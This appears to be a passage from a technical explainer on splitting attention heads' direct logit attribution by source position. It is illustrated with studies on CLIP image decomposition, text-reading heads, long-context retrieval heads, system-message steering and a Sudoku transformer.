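Each term is what position $j$ adds to the logit of token $t$ through head $h$. With the scale $s$ frozen, the terms add up exactly to the head's DLA. (In models that normalize the attention output, one first has to multiply $W_O v_j$ by the gain $g$.)

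Suppose two heads, F and G, each attend to three positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| F's contribution to the logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G's attention weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| G's contribution to the logit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both heads have a DLA of 2, but F's comes entirely from position 1 and G's entirely from the other two positions. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the attention weights, since G attends mostly to position 1 and F hardly attends to it. Terms can also cancel in the total, so a head that adds 5 from one position and −5 from another has a DLA of zero.

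The split shows which positions a head read from, but the information may have first appeared elsewhere in the text. By the middle of a model, earlier heads have already moved information between positions.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses the split to choose which heads to edit when a system message and a user message conflict. It selects heads in which the user message contributes more to the model's first output token than the system message does, then scales up the system message's value vectors in those heads and scales down the user message's. Multiplying a value vector by 1.5 multiplies that position's term by 1.5 without changing the head's other terms, whereas raising one attention weight lowers the others because the weights must sum to one. In one test, the edit raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%.

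### CLIP's image representation

An early use of the split was on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for sentences such as "An image of a dog" and picks the closest.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions whose image encoder is a transformer. This encoder treats patches of the image as tokens and adds one extra token, the class token. A matrix $P$ maps the class token's final vector to the shared space. The image's vector is therefore a sum over layers, heads and patches, plus terms for the MLPs and the initial class token. Patch $i$ contributes, through head $h$ of layer $l$,

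$$c_{i,l,h} = P\, A_i\, W_O W_V\, z_i ,$$

where $A_i$ is the class token's attention weight on the patch and $z_i$ is the patch's normalized vector. The dot product of $c_{i,l,h}$ with a sentence's vector shows how much this term favours the sentence. The sentence's vector plays the role of a token's unembedding vector, so one can measure a head's contribution to any description one can write down. They freeze the scale of the final normalization, as in DLA, and divide its constant part equally among the terms.

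To find out which layers matter, they replaced the layers' terms in this final sum with their averages over many images and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B, the smallest of three models, and by less than two percentage points in ViT-L and ViT-H.

Averaging the terms of all attention layers except the last four also changed accuracy little, but averaging those of the last four reduced it drastically, so most of the direct contribution comes from these four layers.

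CLIP may still depend on its MLPs and early layers, because Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the final sum, and the late heads still read everything the earlier layers had written. Direct contributions tend to be larger in the late layers of language models too. In one language model that Oskin studied, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 strongest components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the 16 strongest from the earlier half changed 29%.

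Splitting attribution by patch can locate objects in an image. For each patch, Gandelsman and colleagues summed the contributions from all heads and measured how much the sum favoured the name of the object in the image. They subtracted the average score over all class names, which removes whatever a patch adds to every class alike, and counted patches above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, this labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights and 70.3% for the best other method they tested. Raw attention weights can show that CLIP attends to a patch, but not which class the patch supports.

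They also used the split by head. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, an algorithm chose from about 3,500 sentences those that accounted for most of the variation in the head's contribution. Some heads' sentences shared a theme, such as colours, letters, numbers of objects or places. They then replaced the contributions of the heads for places with their averages and tested the model on photographs of water birds and land birds, which CLIP tends to classify by the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so not all of the gain depends on choosing the right heads. In ViT-H the gain was smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

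*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) makes a gain from random heads less surprising. It ablated CLIP's heads one at a time on an image retrieval task and found that removing a single head sometimes improved recall, by up to 1.2%. Another follow-up, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), extended the approach to CLIP models that use ResNet, an older kind of image network, and split the output into contributions from pairs of neurons and heads.

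### Heads that read text in images

CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the photograph. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible by checking which patches drive each head's output.

They first trained a dictionary of features for each head, where a feature is a direction in the head's output that is active on only a few images. If $g_j$ is how strongly position $j$'s value vector points along a feature, the head's output along that feature is $\sum_j A_j g_j$. They then computed how this sum changes when the attention score of position $j$, before the softmax, rises slightly:

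$$A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k\Big).$$

This value is positive only if the position supports the feature more than the head's weighted average does. If a head's positive values fall mostly on patches with writing, it is a text-reading head.

To test this, Liu and colleagues made the class token attend only to itself in those heads. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on four sets of images with misleading text rose from 45.6–57.7% to 70.8–76.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%.

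They also tried suppressing a head only when its output norm, measured after the output projection, was well above its usual value on images without text. This compares a head with itself, so it avoids the problems of comparing norms between heads. For heads chosen by a different criterion, it cut the accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points. But it also protected less against misleading text, and accuracy on one set of images with such text fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

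### Heads that retrieve an answer from a long text

In a language model, the source of a head's contribution can show whether the head takes the answer from a particular passage. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives by the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in France. In 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to find "retrieval heads". A head scores when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model produces. This rule works when the model copies the attended word, but it misses a head that attends to "Tower" and writes "Yuki". The best head under this rule scored 0.97 on a copying task but only 0.03 on questions like the one about France.

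*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* replaces the rule with DLA split by position. Let $\phi_j$ be position $j$'s contribution to the logit of the correct answer token, without the final normalization. If the passage has $n$ of the text's $N$ tokens, the head's score is

$$S = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{passage}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{passage}} \phi_j ,$$

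averaged over answer tokens in trials that the model got right. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the passage. A head that adds the same amount from every position scores zero, however large its DLA.

The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. A 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" through one head, and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. More than nine tenths of this head's total comes from outside the passage, but tokens in the passage contribute about 20 times as much on average as tokens elsewhere.

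The paper tested the score on Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma-3 (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1 (32B). The task was NoLiMa, which hides a statement in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that requires understanding the statement. On 800 new trials, the paper ablated the highest-scoring heads and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

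| How the heads were ranked (Qwen3-8B) | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, on a copying task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

With random heads, the result stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 heads by contribution brought the answer score close to zero in five of the six models. In Qwen3-32B, the score was 0.077.

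The paper's "mean ablation" replaces each head's query with an average query, but doesn't replace the head's output. The head still writes whatever it collects, but the question can no longer determine where it attends.

### The charge of circularity

The score picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To check whether this explains the results, the paper also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which it describes as making equally large contributions to the answer's logit, but mainly from outside the passage. If a large contribution were enough, ablating these heads should have done similar damage, but the answers stayed about as good as with random heads ablated. The size of a head's attribution alone therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the head for the task.

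But the control is weaker than it appears in the paper, because a negative score can have another cause. In a text of 3,000 tokens with a 12-token passage, a head that gets nothing from the passage scores −1 only if its contributions from elsewhere total 249. A head that gets −1 from the passage and nothing from elsewhere has the same score. According to an appendix to the paper, heads that lower the answer's logit get negative scores. Many of the 50 heads may do this, like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, and ablating such heads should not make the answers worse.

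The intervention may also have had little effect on what the 50 heads write. If a head draws a little from every source position, changing its query may hardly change its output. A better control would pick heads with large positive contributions from outside the passage and remove their outputs.

Other tasks give better evidence against circularity. After the top-scoring heads were ablated, the models could still identify which country a city belongs to, answer questions about well-known people and do simple sums almost as well as before. If these heads just strengthened whatever answer the model was about to give, performance on those tasks should have dropped too. But the heads aren't specific to questions that require understanding. In five of the six models, ablating them also harmed plain copying from a long text, though less.

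### How much the write adds to attention

The contribution score differs from Wu and colleagues' rule by including what a head writes and by comparing the passage with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, the paper computed the same comparison with attention weights in place of $\phi_j$. Ablating the top 50 heads by this measure brought Qwen3-8B to 0.148. Comparing positions therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the older rule's 0.292, and including the write accounts for the rest. Including the write made a bigger difference in Qwen3-32B (0.077 compared with 0.346) but little in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1.

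In Gemma-3-27B, ranking heads by attention weights worked better than ranking them by contribution. With 20 heads ablated, the answer score was 0.118 for the attention ranking and 0.369 for the contribution ranking. The paper tried using the tuned lens to correct for how later layers change what a head writes, but this helped only when many heads were ablated.

Normalization may be part of the reason. The paper's formula leaves out the gain that Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 apply to the attention output, which inflates the scores of heads in layers with a large total output. The tuned-lens version starts from the same uncorrected outputs, so it wouldn't fix this. The missing gain might also explain why several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B scored high, although patching them one at a time showed no comparable effect. Qwen3 has no such normalization, and its highest scores are all in the last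 quarter of the layers.

But normalization can't explain every disagreement with patching, because attribution and patching shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, compared with three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore claims only that its top heads matter as a group. This is reasonable because attribution and ablation often disagree about single heads.

### Sudoku heads that rule out digits

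Attribution and ablation agree better in a model trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. The eight-layer transformer in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, so we can easily see which part of the grid a head attends to. Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box or to a group of rows or columns. Such a head seems, from DLA, to lower the logits of digits already in the region it attends to (see the first section).

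If so, removing the head should make illegal placements in that region more likely. At the token that ends the list of clues, the study replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. It then measured how the logits of illegal placements changed in each head's own region and in another region of the same type.

| Region the head attends to | Change in that region | Change in the other region |
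|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Central box | +0.937 | −0.108 |

The logits rose where DLA predicted and fell slightly elsewhere, so later layers did not fully compensate for the missing heads. The study doesn't compare the size of these ablation effects with the heads' DLA. The effects also exclude any suppression that is part of a head's average output.

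The study tested only three heads and computed DLA for each head as a whole. The claim that the suppression comes from the digits in a head's region is inferred from where the head attends. Splitting the DLA by position would test this directly by showing whether a head lowers the logits for a 7 because of what it reads at the token that placed a 7.
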